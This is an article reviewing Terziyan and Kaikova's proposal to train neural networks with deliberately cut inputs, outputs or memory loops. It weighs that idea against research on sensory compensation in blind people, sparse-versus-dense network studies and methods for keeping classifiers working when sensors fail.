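# Complementary AI: neural networks trained with deliberate disabilities, and limited models as parts of human-AI systems

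## The idea and its origin

Complementary artificial intelligence is an approach to machine learning in which engineers train a neural network with some of its parts deliberately missing. Vagan Terziyan and Olena Kaikova, of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, proposed it in *Neural Networks With Disabilities* (2022), which the journal *Neural Computation* first published online in October 2021. A neural network is a program made of many small, linked calculating units. Training adjusts the strength of these links, example by example, until the program's answers are mostly right. Terziyan and Kaikova use "disability" to mean a link, input, output or memory loop that the engineer removes before or during training.

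The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a network disabled on purpose may come out of training stronger than the same network trained intact, just as a person who lives with a disability sometimes develops unusual strength in another ability. The second is that if a system can observe how a person with a disability carries out a mental task and detect where the performance falls short of the target, it should be possible to train a model automatically to fill that gap. Terziyan and Kaikova imagine the result as a personal cognitive assistant.

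### Coolabilities

The analogy comes from writing about the labour market. In *Coolabilities* (2017), Grundwag, Nordfors and Yirmiya proposed a general name for the enhanced abilities that may accompany disabling conditions. Their starting examples were blind people with exceptional hearing and autistic people with a superior sense for detail. They supposed that many other conditions came with similar strengths that nobody had yet investigated.

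Two years later David Nordfors and Chally Grundwag, now with V. R. Ferose, made the economic case in Communications of the ACM. They argued that employers should fit jobs to people's particular strengths instead of fitting people into existing jobs, and that people with coolabilities were an underused resource to start with. They described coolabilities by three attributes, which can overlap. A singular coolability is innate and belongs to the condition, as when the auditory cortex of deaf people helps them interpret visual cues and vibrations. A compensatory one develops after a loss, as when people who use wheelchairs gain hand strength. A contextual one comes from a setting that makes a weakness useful, without any change in the person. For example, poor hearing can be an advantage in a noisy workplace.

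These two publications support coolability only as a hypothesis with examples, although Terziyan and Kaikova describe it as a discovery. The 2019 article pairs six conditions with typical strengths but gives no measurements, and it calls for systematic measurement.

When Terziyan and Kaikova applied the idea to neural networks, they kept the singular and compensatory kinds but left out the contextual one, which seems a pity because it is the easiest to carry over. If a network has no link to a certain sensor, noise from that sensor cannot cause it to make errors. The network gains an advantage from the change in its surroundings without becoming any stronger itself.

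### What the loss of a sense does for people

Some compensation is real and well measured. *A Genetic Basis for Mechanosensory Traits in Humans* reports touch tests on 57 people with visual impairments so severe that they read Braille. The finest spatial detail they could feel with the index finger averaged 1.38 mm, against 1.63 mm in the comparison group, but they were no better at detecting vibration.

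Terziyan and Kaikova introduce coolabilities with the example of echolocation. Some blind people click with their mouths and use the echoes to locate objects. In *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance* (2019), Thaler, De Vos and colleagues tested eight blind people who had used echolocation daily for more than three years. The participants could detect a 3 cm shift in an object half a metre away, and a 7 cm shift at a metre and a half.

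Sighted people can also learn this skill, although Terziyan and Kaikova attribute it to blind people's reassigned pathways in the visual cortex and describe it as unimaginable to others. In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people in 20 sessions over ten weeks. The participants judged the size and orientation of objects by echo, found their way through virtual mazes and practised in real buildings and streets. Both groups improved considerably, and by the end some participants performed about as well as experts. Blindness did not affect how fast they learned. The sighted people did better on some measures, probably because they were younger (median age 26 against 45) or had better hearing in both ears.

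The groups were small, and Norman and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests the opposite, in which blind people overtook sighted people after four sessions with a device that turns images into touch. But losing one sense does not improve the others at every task. Norman and colleagues also list hearing tasks, such as judging a sound's vertical position, at which people blind from an early age may do worse than sighted people.

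If blindness does not explain skill at echolocation, practice is the obvious alternative, and research on touch also points to practice. In *Tactile Spatial Acuity Enhancement in Blindness*, Wong, Gnanakumaran and Goldreich (2011) tested whether the absence of sight itself sharpens touch or whether years of relying on touch do. Their evidence favoured experience. Grant, Thiagarajah and Sathian found that blind Braille readers were initially much better than sighted people at telling apart fine dot patterns similar to Braille, but that the difference disappeared once both groups had practised.

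In the study of 57 blind people, however, the finger on the other hand was about as sharp as the main reading finger, which is hard to explain by training one finger alone. According to *Developmental plasticity of texture discrimination following early vision loss*, opossums blinded early in life could tell apart sandpapers that differed by 25 thousandths of a millimetre, while sighted opossums needed a difference of 100 thousandths. The blind opossums' advantage can't come from reading Braille, but it could still come from practice, since an animal without sight has more reason to explore by touch.

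The closest human counterpart to switching off an input is a blindfold. In *Short-Term Visual Deprivation Does Not Enhance Passive Tactile Spatial Acuity*, Wong, Hackeman and colleagues (2011) report three experiments with 158 people. They deprived sighted volunteers of vision for periods from under ten minutes to nearly two hours and found no improvement in the volunteers' sense of touch.

Whether blindness reorganises the brain is a separate dispute. For decades the standard account was that a blind person's visual cortex takes on new work. Makin and Krakauer (2023) challenged this in *Against cortical reorganisation*. Under their strict test, a brain area must receive a new kind of input, perform a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain, and pass on the result in a way that supports a new behaviour. They argue that the evidence from blindness does not meet this test. The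 visual cortex does respond to sound and touch in blind people, but those inputs may have been present all along, too faint to notice while vision dominated. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper attributes remarkable abilities of this sort to "hard work, repetition and training".

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the test as reasonable but doubt that faint old inputs can explain everything. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds more strongly as spoken sentences become grammatically more complex, and a stronger response goes with better performance on such sentences. This is very different from the area's usual function. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares 475 infants with blind and sighted adults, and finds that the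 coupling between the infants' secondary visual areas and the rest of the brain resembles that of blind adults more than that of sighted adults. Some of what looked like rewiring after blindness may therefore be everyone's starting state, which sight then alters.

The behavioural results matter more for the analogy with networks than the dispute over mechanism does, and they are not encouraging. If people gain mainly because they use the remaining sense more, a disabled network trained on the same examples as an intact one gets no such benefit, because it has had no extra practice. The first assumption could still be true of networks, but for different reasons than in people.

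### Simulated disability

Terziyan and Kaikova also draw on the practice of simulating a disability in people who do not have it. They mention powerlifters who train blindfolded to feel their errors better, and a coach of the Barcelona football team who had his players do a drill blindfolded. Teachers also use simulations to try to change attitudes towards disabled people, but the simulations have a poor record of doing so.

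In *Crip For A Day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) ran two experiments, with 60 and 50 undergraduates, who simulated conditions such as dyslexia, hearing loss and impaired mobility. After the simulations, the students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless than before. They reported more warmth towards disabled people, but their attitudes to interacting with them did not improve. In the second experiment, they expressed more pity and discomfort, and were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on accessibility. Terziyan and Kaikova cite this study when describing what simulations involve, but say little about its results.

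The National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Simulations* (2017) describes a similar effect in an experiment with blindfolds. About half of the blindfolded students thought that blind people have trouble living independently, compared with about a third of the others. Its explanation is that a simulation draws attention to the initial hardship of becoming blind rather than to the adjustment that follows.

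*Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* (Ma and Mak, 2022) pooled 12 studies in which people temporarily used wheelchairs or crutches. Fear and anxiety rose sharply, but views on social inclusion improved a little, and stereotypes had weakened at later follow-up. Each of these estimates is based on two to five studies.

This is a reason not to assume that a brief simulated loss reproduces what people gain from living with a real one, but it isn't an argument against disabling a network, which has no attitudes to damage.

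### From people to networks

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is the fixed function. During training, the computer compares the network's answer with the correct one and works backward through the layers, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. To remove the input xᵢ, the engineer holds wᵢ at zero. The neuron's output no longer depends on xᵢ, and training adjusts only the other weights.

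Engineers want a neural network to generalise, which means being accurate on examples that were not in its training data. A network with many weights can instead overfit, matching the chance patterns and noise in its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

A missing link might help here, but only by steering training towards weights that work better on new data, which has little to do with blind people's hearing. Cutting a link adds no ability, because an intact network with the same layout can match the disabled one by setting the weight on that link to zero.

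Two standard techniques already work in roughly this way. Dropout switches off a different random set of neurons at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. All the neurons are active when the network is used. Pruning permanently removes connections or sets their weights to zero, usually after identifying those that contribute least. Terziyan and Kaikova cite an experiment in which halving the number of weights reduced accuracy by only 0.1%.

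Terziyan and Kaikova's method is a form of pruning with a different aim. Ordinary pruning keeps the important connections, whereas they choose in advance which connections to cut, and accept that these may be important, because they want a network that can still work without them. Their conclusion describes the coolability effect as a "well-structured special regularization technique", where regularisation means any measure against overfitting. This explanation is more modest than the human analogy and better supported by how the method works.

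### Four kinds of disability

Terziyan and Kaikova define disability for any autonomous agent, which they picture as a system that keeps a balance between its own state and its surroundings. This balancing can go wrong in four ways, which a home heating system can illustrate (the example is not theirs).

- **Sensory disability:** the agent cannot get enough data about itself or its surroundings. The thermometer in the living room has failed, so the controller has no temperature to work with.
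- **Limited self-awareness:** the data arrive, but the agent cannot evaluate the mismatch between its own state and the world. The thermometer reads 14 degrees, but the controller has lost its target temperature and so registers no need for heat.
- **Limited decision-making:** the agent detects the mismatch but cannot choose a response. The controller registers that the room is too cold, and a fault in its program stops it from choosing between the boiler and the electric heater.
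- **Functional disability:** the agent has chosen the best action and cannot carry it out. The controller sends the signal to start the boiler, and a valve is stuck.

Terziyan and Kaikova defined more disabilities than they tested. They built networks with sensory disabilities (missing inputs) and functional disabilities (missing outputs). They added a memory disability for networks in which a neuron normally receives its own earlier output through a loop. Their closing list of the disabilities they studied omits limited self-awareness and limited decision-making.

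### Three claims in one word

The word "complementary" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a disabled network performs better than an intact one. An engineer can test this without human participants by training both on the same data, keeping their sizes comparable and counting their errors on new examples.

Another idea is that a model can compensate for a human weakness. To do this, it has to be right where the person is wrong, and the person has to accept its answer in those cases. High accuracy doesn't guarantee either condition, because a very accurate network may still fail on exactly the cases its user gets wrong. A model also doesn't need a disability to be useful here, just as a pocket calculator makes up for weak mental arithmetic without having anything removed from it.

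Another claim is that a limited model is safer because it can do less harm if someone has withheld knowledge or the power to act from it. Such a model might well be less accurate than an unrestricted one and still be the better choice. Terziyan and Kaikova, by contrast, use "protection" to mean keeping a system running when an attacker destroys one of its sensors or controls.

Their experiments test only resilience to that sort of damage and the claim about performance. They ran most of them on synthetic data and one on images in a NATO-funded project, and they report no trial with human decision-makers. The cognitive assistant appears in the second assumption, but none of the paper's three research questions concerns it. In the conclusion, Terziyan and Kaikova define complementary AI as a set of techniques for AI systems that have a disability or may come under attack. This definition no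 longer includes the person whose gaps the model was meant to fill.

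## Networks trained with connections missing

Terziyan and Kaikova build their disabled networks one neuron at a time. An intact neuron receives every value from the layer before it and passes its result to every neuron in the layer after it. They disable a neuron by cutting one of these links. For simplicity, they give each neuron at most one disability.

A neuron with a sensory disability, or blind neuron, lacks the connection from one input, which may be the most informative one. A neuron with a functional disability, or barred neuron, lacks the connection to one output, such as one of the classes the network chooses between. It therefore adds nothing to that output's score and gets no correction from that output during training.

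In a network with n inputs and m outputs, the hidden layer between them has n blind neurons (each missing a different input), m barred neurons (each missing a different output) and one intact neuron. Terziyan and Kaikova compare this layer to a team of varied decision-makers who decide together.

Each hidden neuron misses a different input, but no input or output is cut off from the network as a whole. Every input still reaches all but one of the hidden neurons, and every output still receives results from all but one. This is unlike blindness, in which a person loses a whole sense.

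### Counting the connections

Terziyan and Kaikova compare each disabled network with an intact network that has the same number of connections. For example, with 3 inputs and 2 outputs, the disabled layer has 6 neurons, of which 3 are blind, 2 are barred and 1 is intact. Six intact neurons would each have 3 incoming and 2 outgoing connections, or 30 in all. The disabled layer lacks 5 of these, which leaves 25. The matching intact network has 5 neurons with 5 connections each, which is also 25.

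The general count works the same way:

links from the inputs: n(n + m + 1) − n = n(n + m)

links to the outputs: m(n + m + 1) − m = m(n + m)

total: (n + m)²

A layer of n + m intact neurons, each with n + m links, has the same total number of links, because the n + m cuts in the disabled network remove as many links as one whole neuron has. The disabled network therefore always has one more neuron than the intact one, or d more if the designer includes d neurons of each disabled kind.

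### Deeper, recurrent and convolutional versions

Cutting a link between neurons in two hidden layers removes an output from the first neuron and an input from the second. Terziyan and Kaikova call the two neurons a "divorced couple". To make the cuts pair up, they use an odd number of hidden layers and put an intact neuron only in the even-numbered ones.

Their hybrid version has blind neurons in the first hidden layer, barred neurons in the last, and only intact neurons in between. They consider this more natural because connections are then missing only where the network receives input from the outside world or sends output to it.

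In the recurrent version, which processes a sequence step by step, one neuron in each hidden layer has a memory disability. A convolutional network scans an image for local features and then classifies it with fully connected layers. Terziyan and Kaikova remove connections only in those later layers.

The table gives the sizes for 3 inputs and 2 outputs.

| Version | Hidden neurons, disabled | Hidden neurons, intact rival | Connections in each |
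|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| One hidden layer, two neurons of each disabled kind and three intact | 13 | 11 | 55 |
| Three hidden layers, cuts throughout | 16 | 15 | 75 |
| Three hidden layers, hybrid | 14 | 13 | 60 |
| Recurrent, one hidden layer | 7 | 6 | 36 |
| Recurrent, three hidden layers | 19 | 18 | 120 |

The disabled network is larger in every row. The article describes the hybrid network as always having one neuron fewer than the intact network it is compared with, but this must be a slip, because the article's construction rules and example both give it one more. These two networks also differ in shape, with layers of 5, 4 and 5 neurons in the disabled hybrid and 4, 5 and 4 in the intact one.

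### The reported results

Terziyan and Kaikova report that, on synthetic data, the disabled network with one hidden layer made fewer errors on new examples than its intact counterpart, by a margin that varied from case to case. The deep version also did better on average, and the hybrid version did slightly better. When both networks also used other measures against overfitting, the disability still helped somewhat, though the benefit again varied with the data.

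The only result on real data comes from a NATO-funded cyber-defence project, in which researchers attacked a convolutional network with images generated to mislead it. The disabled version improved classification precision by 2 to 10%, depending on the number of training images. The researchers do not say whether these are percentage points.

It is hard to judge how reliable these results are, because the article gives no results tables, numbers of runs or error bars, and describes the synthetic data only as specially generated. These omissions matter a good deal with networks of five or six neurons. Training starts from random weights, and a small network can easily end up with a poor solution by chance, so a handful of runs could favour either design.

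For the recurrent network, the article reports that 15 disabled neurons and one intact neuron, with 75 connections, beat 15 intact neurons with 75 connections. These are the numbers for the deep network without loops, and the sentence is almost identical to the earlier one about that network. Perhaps it was copied without updating the numbers. By the article's own formula, a competing recurrent network with three hidden layers has 18 neurons and 120 connections. As printed, the result does not establish that a deep recurrent network gained anything.

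The NATO result, a precision gain of as much as 10%, is also surprisingly large for what was probably a small change to the network. The article does not give the layer sizes, but image classifiers usually pass many features to their final layers. For a layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the basic design has 111 neurons instead of 110 and cuts 110 of 12,210 links, or less than 1%. Without the layer sizes and the variation between runs, nobody can tell whether the cuts caused the gain.

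Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these comparisons. Terziyan and Kaikova call the work exploratory and invite others to experiment with real data.

### The extra neuron

Terziyan and Kaikova attribute the disabled networks' apparent reduction in errors to compensation. They argue that the blind neurons receive three different two-dimensional projections of three-dimensional data, and that this variety helps the network. But the disabled network also has an extra neuron, which might reduce errors by itself.

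The paper comes close to this point when it notes that its two deep networks share a parent network with 16 neurons and 85 connections. Cutting ten separate links from the parent gives the disabled network, while removing one intact neuron and its ten links gives the rival network. The paper is therefore comparing two ways of pruning. It also cites a theoretical result by Malach and colleagues that pruning single weights can perform strictly better than pruning whole neurons, but does not apply this result to its own comparison.

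Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) ran the closest test of the extra neuron's effect in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?* Wider networks usually perform better, but they also have more weights, and the researchers wanted to know whether the width or the number of weights was responsible. They widened a dense network, one with all its links, by adding neurons or, in image networks, channels. Before training, they permanently removed randomly chosen links until the network had its original number of weights. This is close to what Terziyan and Kaikova did, except that here the links were chosen at random.

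One of their networks was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The dense version had a width of 64 and 11.7 million weights, and it classified 68.03% of the test images correctly. Wider versions had connections missing, which kept the number of weights the same. Their accuracy rose to 69.56% at a width of 90, 70.02% at 128 and 70.66% at 181, then fell to 70.53% at 256. A dense network with a width of 181 reached 70.91% with 90.7 million weights, so widening the network to 181 without adding weights produced about nine tenths of that gain.

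They also trained networks with a single hidden layer, which are closer to the basic disabled design, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network had 3,970 weights. The dense one had five hidden neurons and was right about 90% of the time. The best sparse ones had either 80 hidden neurons with 6% of the possible connections or 160 with 3%, and were right 96.3% of the time.

These results look solid. Golubeva and colleagues ran each ImageNet experiment once, but when they repeated two from other random starting points, accuracy varied by less than 0.1%. For the other ResNet-18 experiments, they averaged three runs. They tuned the learning rate for the smallest dense network, so the settings should, if anything, have favoured the dense networks. The benefit was greatest when the original network was narrow, and it disappeared once the network had too few connections to fit its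 training examples.

They also propose an explanation. Before training, a network with random weights already treats some pairs of inputs as more alike than others, and a function called a kernel records these similarities. As a dense network grows wider, its kernel approaches a fixed form. Golubeva and colleagues conjecture that a network performs best when its kernel starts out close to that form. For one hidden layer with d inputs, n neurons and a share p of the links kept, they estimate the average squared distance from it as:

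distance ≈ (1/4d) × [¼(1/√p − 1)² + (d/n)(1 − 1/π²)]

Adding neurons shrinks the second term, while cutting links increases the first. If the number of weights stays fixed, so does the product np, and the distance is smallest when p is about √(np/4d). In the test of the formula, the dense network had 784 inputs and 8 hidden neurons, which puts the best value of p at about 5%, with roughly 160 neurons. The measured distance and the test error were in fact lowest at similar widths, but this is a correlation in one simple setting. The formula also assumes many inputs and many neurons, so it can't predict what happens with three inputs.

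A more recent comparison also favours width. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, studied artificial neurons with branches like those of nerve cells, and used ordinary networks as controls. They replaced two large layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with smaller layers that were either dense or had a fixed set of missing links. The dense layers had to be narrower to keep the number of weights the same. Averaged over five runs, the sparse version scored 50.96% and the dense one 50.02% with about 1.4 million weights, and 45.63% and 34.13% with about 226,000. The sparse version was ahead at four of the five sizes tested, and the dense version led by 0.3 percentage points at the second largest.

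Regularisation does not explain this advantage. When Safaai and colleagues tuned regularisation separately for each kind of network at the largest and smallest sizes, the gaps were no smaller than before (1.6 and 11.5 points respectively). If the missing links had helped mainly by preventing overfitting, other measures against overfitting should have helped the dense network catch up.

The effect was less clear in an MNIST experiment in *Random Sparse Lifts* (2025). Sparse networks again appeared to beat dense ones with the same number of weights, but the paper considers the gap too small to support a conclusion. It also notes that counting weights leaves out the storage a sparse network needs to record which links exist.

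The same trade-off between links and neurons arises in recurrent networks. *Balancing Sparse RNNs with Hyperparameterization Benefiting Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that the number of weights in a dense recurrent network determines the size of its hidden layer. A sparse network with the same number of weights can have a larger hidden layer.

Terziyan and Kaikova widened their smallest network only from 5 neurons to 6, a factor of 1.2, so the large gains on MNIST don't show how much improvement to expect in their case. But on ImageNet, widening by a factor of 1.4 was enough to add 1.5 percentage points. An extra neuron could well account for a modest improvement in a very narrow network, and their experiments can't rule this out.

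### Output cuts that cost nothing

The equal count hides another advantage for the disabled network. This follows from the design, and nobody has tested it experimentally. It applies when the network uses softmax, the usual way of turning the scores for several classes into probabilities. With two classes whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

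The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. A hidden neuron with result h and outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ adds v₁h to the first score and v₂h to the second, so it changes the difference by (v₁ − v₂)h. The designer can cut the second link, set the first weight to v₁ − v₂ and get exactly the same probabilities for every input, so a barred neuron can do everything that an intact one can. If the weights are 3 and 1, for example, the new first weight is 2.

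A barred neuron can still favour either of the two classes, because its weight to the remaining class can be negative, and lowering that class's score favours the other class just as much as raising the other's score would. Terziyan and Kaikova, however, describe the neuron as able to vote only for the remaining class. The neuron also needs the correction from only one output during training, because with the standard error measure for softmax, the corrections at the two outputs are equal and opposite.

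The argument extends to any number of classes. Subtracting one of a neuron's outgoing weights from all of them sets that weight to zero and changes every class's score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. With m classes, a neuron therefore needs only m − 1 outgoing weights.

This changes the totals in the example with 3 inputs and 2 outputs to 21 independent weights for the disabled network and 20 for its rival. Both have 15 weights on the input side, but on the output side the disabled network has 6 independent weights, one for each neuron, and the rival has 5. With ten classes, the disabled network would have nine more independent weights than its rival, even though the numbers of connections are equal.

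It also simplifies the comparison. Since the two barred neurons are as capable as intact ones, the disabled network is equivalent to three intact neurons and three blind ones, while the other network has five intact neurons. Removing three intact neurons from each leaves three blind neurons against two intact ones. In general, the comparison is between n neurons that each lack one input and n − 1 neurons that lack none. Only the missing inputs could produce compensation here, because the missing outputs don't reduce what the neurons can do.

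However, two networks that can compute the same things may still learn differently. Under the simplest form of training, for instance, the difference between two outgoing weights changes twice as fast as a single weight. The argument covers only links that lead directly to a softmax output, so the cuts between hidden layers in the deep version do reduce what the network can compute. It also does not apply to a controller that sets several motors independently, because each motor responds to its own score rather than to a difference between scores.

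### Different inputs, different errors

A better argument for the blind neurons is that parts of a system tend to make different errors when they receive different information, and those errors can cancel out. For example, if three classifiers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. The vote is right only 70% of the time if the classifiers always fail on the same cases.

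Tin Kam Ho of Bell Laboratories built a successful method on this principle. *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* (Ho, 1998) describes a program that trains many decision trees, each of which classifies a case through a sequence of simple tests. Each tree can use only a random half of the available features. The program then combines the trees' classifications by vote.

Ho compared forests of 100 such trees with forests of 100 trees that each had all the features but a different random sample of the training examples. On a set of DNA sequences, two trees with different features gave the same answer in 75% of test cases on average, compared with 91% for trees trained on different samples. On images of letters, the figures were 66% and 82%. The trees with missing features were sometimes less accurate individually, but their forests were more accurate on these data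 sets, so limiting each tree improved the forest as a whole.

The effect is probably weaker in the disabled networks than in Ho's trees. Each of Ho's trees learns separately to solve the whole problem, so each contributes its own prediction to the vote. The hidden neurons in a network learn together from a shared error. None of them has to be right by itself, and nothing in the training keeps their errors independent.

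Ho also warns against using the method on data with very few features, because a tree may then be unable to distinguish cases from different classes. The forest had no great advantage over a single tree on a set of space shuttle data with nine features, and the method did poorly on several small data sets with eight or nine features. Ho's remedy was to create extra features by combining the existing ones.

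In the network with three inputs, each blind neuron loses a third of its inputs. With many inputs the loss is negligible, but then the neurons hardly differ. If there are 100 inputs and each neuron is missing a different one, any two neurons share 98. On the DNA data, which had 180 features, Ho got the best or nearly the best results by withholding half of them from each tree. Withholding only one would have made the trees almost identical.

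Terziyan and Kaikova compare their method with dropout, which they describe as producing a set of partly disabled models that work better together than the complete model does alone. Dropout keeps changing which neurons are missing, but the cuts in their method stay the same throughout training, so the neurons can adapt to one another as they would in an ordinary network.

### Separating compensation from width

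Terziyan and Kaikova's first assumption was that a disabled network may outperform the same network trained intact. Testing this requires comparing networks of equal width, which their experiments did not do. Other researchers' results at equal width mostly count against the assumption. In *Random Sparse Lifts*, the sparse networks did slightly worse than dense ones of similar width. Golubeva and colleagues found one exception on ImageNet. At width 90, the sparse network scored 69.56%, while the dense one, with about twice as many weights, scored 69.11%. At every greater width, the dense network scored higher.

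Tomczak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks*, tested whether the pattern of missing links affects accuracy. He trained networks with fixed sets of missing links on four data sets, using five random starting points for each arrangement. In some networks every neuron had about the same number of links, and in others a few neurons had many and the rest had few. With 90% of the links removed, all the networks came within 0.2 to 0.6% of dense networks of the same width. How he distributed the links among the neurons made no significant difference to accuracy.

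In one arrangement, each neuron kept only the first inputs in the list, and accuracy on MNIST was 75.0%, compared with 97.5% for a better spread. The later inputs reached few neurons or none, so the network made almost no use of them. The disabled networks avoid this problem because they spread their cuts evenly over the inputs.

Choosing the links during training can help when a network has few of them. In the smallest networks that Safaai and colleagues tested with tuned regularisation, learned links scored 47.41% and fixed links 45.76%, but in the largest there was almost no difference. In one recurrent task in *Balancing Sparse RNNs with Hyperparameterization Benefiting Meta-Learning*, uniformly sparse and uniformly dense networks both did well, but networks that combined sparse and dense blocks did far worse. The position of the missing links can therefore matter, but these results are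 not evidence for cutting one link per neuron according to a plan that ignores the data.

A small experiment could settle the matter for the original design. It needs four networks, shown here for 3 inputs and 2 outputs.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Connections | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned cuts | 6 | 25 | Three blind and two barred neurons |
| Random cuts | 6 | 25 | Any five links |
| Narrow and intact | 5 | 25 | None |
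| Wide and intact | 6 | 30 | None |

If the extra neuron explains the improvement, the networks with planned and random cuts should do equally well, and both should beat the narrow network but not the wide intact one. If cutting links reduces overfitting whichever links are cut, the two should again do equally well, but both should also beat the wide intact network. The results would support Terziyan and Kaikova's explanation only if the network with planned cuts beat both the one with random cuts and the wide intact one.

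Networks this small train in seconds, so a researcher could train each design from several hundred random starting points and publish the full spread of results. The researcher should tune regularisation separately for each design. For classification with softmax, a second round should put all the cuts on the input side, since removing one output connection per neuron doesn't limit what the network can compute. It would also be worth repeating the test with 30 and 300 inputs and withholding a larger share from each blind neuron, as Ho did with trees. If Tomczak's results carry over to such small networks, planned and random cuts should perform about equally well.

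## Preparing a network for lost inputs and outputs

The cuts described so far never remove a whole input from the network, but when a sensor breaks after training, every neuron loses that input at once. Terziyan and Kaikova designed a second kind of network for this case. Their idea that training a network with parts missing can prepare it to lose them has more support from other research than any of their other ideas.

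A made-up alarm for a water pump shows why an ordinary network fails. It has sensors for vibration, heat and noise, and each reads 1 when something is wrong and 0 otherwise. Vibration is the most reliable sign of trouble, so training has given it the largest weight:

score = 4 × vibration + 1 × heat + 1 × noise − 3

The alarm sounds if the score is above zero. In a breakdown, all the sensors read 1 and the score is 4 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 3. If the vibration sensor fails and sends 0, the same breakdown scores 0 + 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the alarm stays silent even though both working sensors indicate a fault.

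The remaining data are good enough, but the weights don't suit them. An alarm trained on heat and noise alone might give each a weight of 2. It would then score 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and sound.

### One channel for each loss

Terziyan and Kaikova train the backup in advance. For n inputs and m outputs, their network has n + 1 input channels and m + 1 output channels. One channel of each type is intact, and each of the others completely lacks one particular input or output. For example, the channel for a lost vibration sensor contains no neuron that receives vibration data. This design is much closer to blindness than the single-layer designs are.

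The engineer trains one pair of channels at a time, always on the same data, and freezes the weights of all other channels. Training every pair takes (n + 1)(m + 1) sessions for a network with n inputs and m outputs, or 12 sessions for 3 inputs and 2 outputs. In normal use, the data pass through the intact pair. When a part fails, the system switches to the channel trained without it.

In simulated attacks on synthetic data, this network outperformed an ordinary one by up to 20%. Terziyan and Kaikova give no average gain and do not say whether the 20% is in percentage points. The ordinary network was also a weak baseline because it had not been prepared for damage. A single network trained with inputs removed at random would have been a stronger baseline.

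The channels are not fully separate, either. Each input channel takes part in m + 1 sessions, so a session that prepares for a lost output can change weights that the intact network also uses. The article says that the pairs train "(almost) in isolation" but does not explain how to stop later sessions from damaging what the network learned in earlier ones.

Lost outputs raise a further problem because each training example has only one correct output. If a session removes that output, nothing in the data indicates the best substitute. An ordinary classifier can already drop the lost output and choose the highest-scoring one that remains, and it isn't clear what the extra channels could learn beyond that.

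The design also covers few kinds of damage. A pair of channels can handle one lost input together with one lost output, but the simulated attacks destroyed only one part at a time. With 10 sensors, preparing for every combination of zero to three losses would take 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 input channels, and preparing for every possible combination would take 1,024.

Finally, the system has to detect what has failed. Suppose that the intact channel is right 95% of the time with all its sensors and 50% of the time with one dead, that the backup is right 85% of the time, and that the sensor is dead in 1% of cases. Switching to the backup when the sensor is dead adds 35 points in those cases, or 0.35 points on average. Each false alarm lowers accuracy by 10 points, because the system ignores a working sensor. A fault detector that raises a false alarm in more than about 3.5% of healthy cases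 therefore lowers average accuracy, even if it catches every real failure.

### Training against the worst deletion

An older method needs neither channels nor a switch. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treat training as a game in which an opponent may delete up to K inputs from each example and always deletes the ones that do most harm. The training program looks for the weights w that minimise:

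½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ]₊

Here xᵢ holds the inputs of example i, and yᵢ is its correct class, +1 or −1. The product yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is large when the classifier is clearly right. The brackets with a plus sign turn any negative value into zero, and C sets how much errors count relative to the size of the weights. The term sᵢ represents the opponent and is the sum of the K largest values of yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, the support that the correct answer gets from its K most helpful inputs.

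Suppose K = 1 and the pump in the alarm example breaks down. In the formula, the −3 is the weight of an extra input that is always 1 and that the opponent may not delete. The sensors contribute 4, 1 and 1, so the intact score is 4 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 3. The opponent deletes vibration, which makes s = 4 and the penalty 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. With weights of 2, 2 and 2, the intact score is still 3, but the worst deletion removes only 2, so the penalty is 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. Training therefore moves towards the even weights, and with these the alarm still works after losing any one sensor.

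However, an alarm with even weights loses some of the benefit of its best sensor. If the heat and noise sensors both give a false reading on a hot, loud day while the pump is fine, the original alarm scores −1 and correctly stays silent, but the alarm with even weights scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and sounds.

Globerson and Roweis compared their method with a standard linear support vector machine (SVM). In a synthetic test with 20 inputs, one of them highly informative, the SVM made more errors the more often that input was missing, while the new method's error stayed roughly constant. They also trained both methods to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, with 50 examples of each digit. When they then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random, the new method again lost less accuracy. On one public collection of emails, the new method filtered spam better even when no words were missing, perhaps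 because the SVM had overfitted its 50 training emails.

K needs tuning. With 50 random deletions, the method distinguished 4s from 7s best at K = 25, because a well-chosen deletion does more damage than a random one. Globerson and Roweis chose K using separate examples with the same number of deletions as the test, which an engineer can't do without knowing how many deletions to expect.

Their opponent can also delete different inputs from different examples, whereas a dead sensor is missing from every example. Globerson and Roweis describe a version for that case, but they could solve it only by checking every possible set of K inputs. That is feasible for 3 of 10 sensors, which gives 120 sets, but not for 25 of 784 pixels.

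### Removing whole sensors at random

Researchers now mostly train one network and switch off whole sensors at random during training. The method works like dropout, except that it removes a camera or a microphone instead of individual neurons. The same weights have to work with and without each sensor, so researchers don't need to train a separate network for each possible combination of lost sensors.

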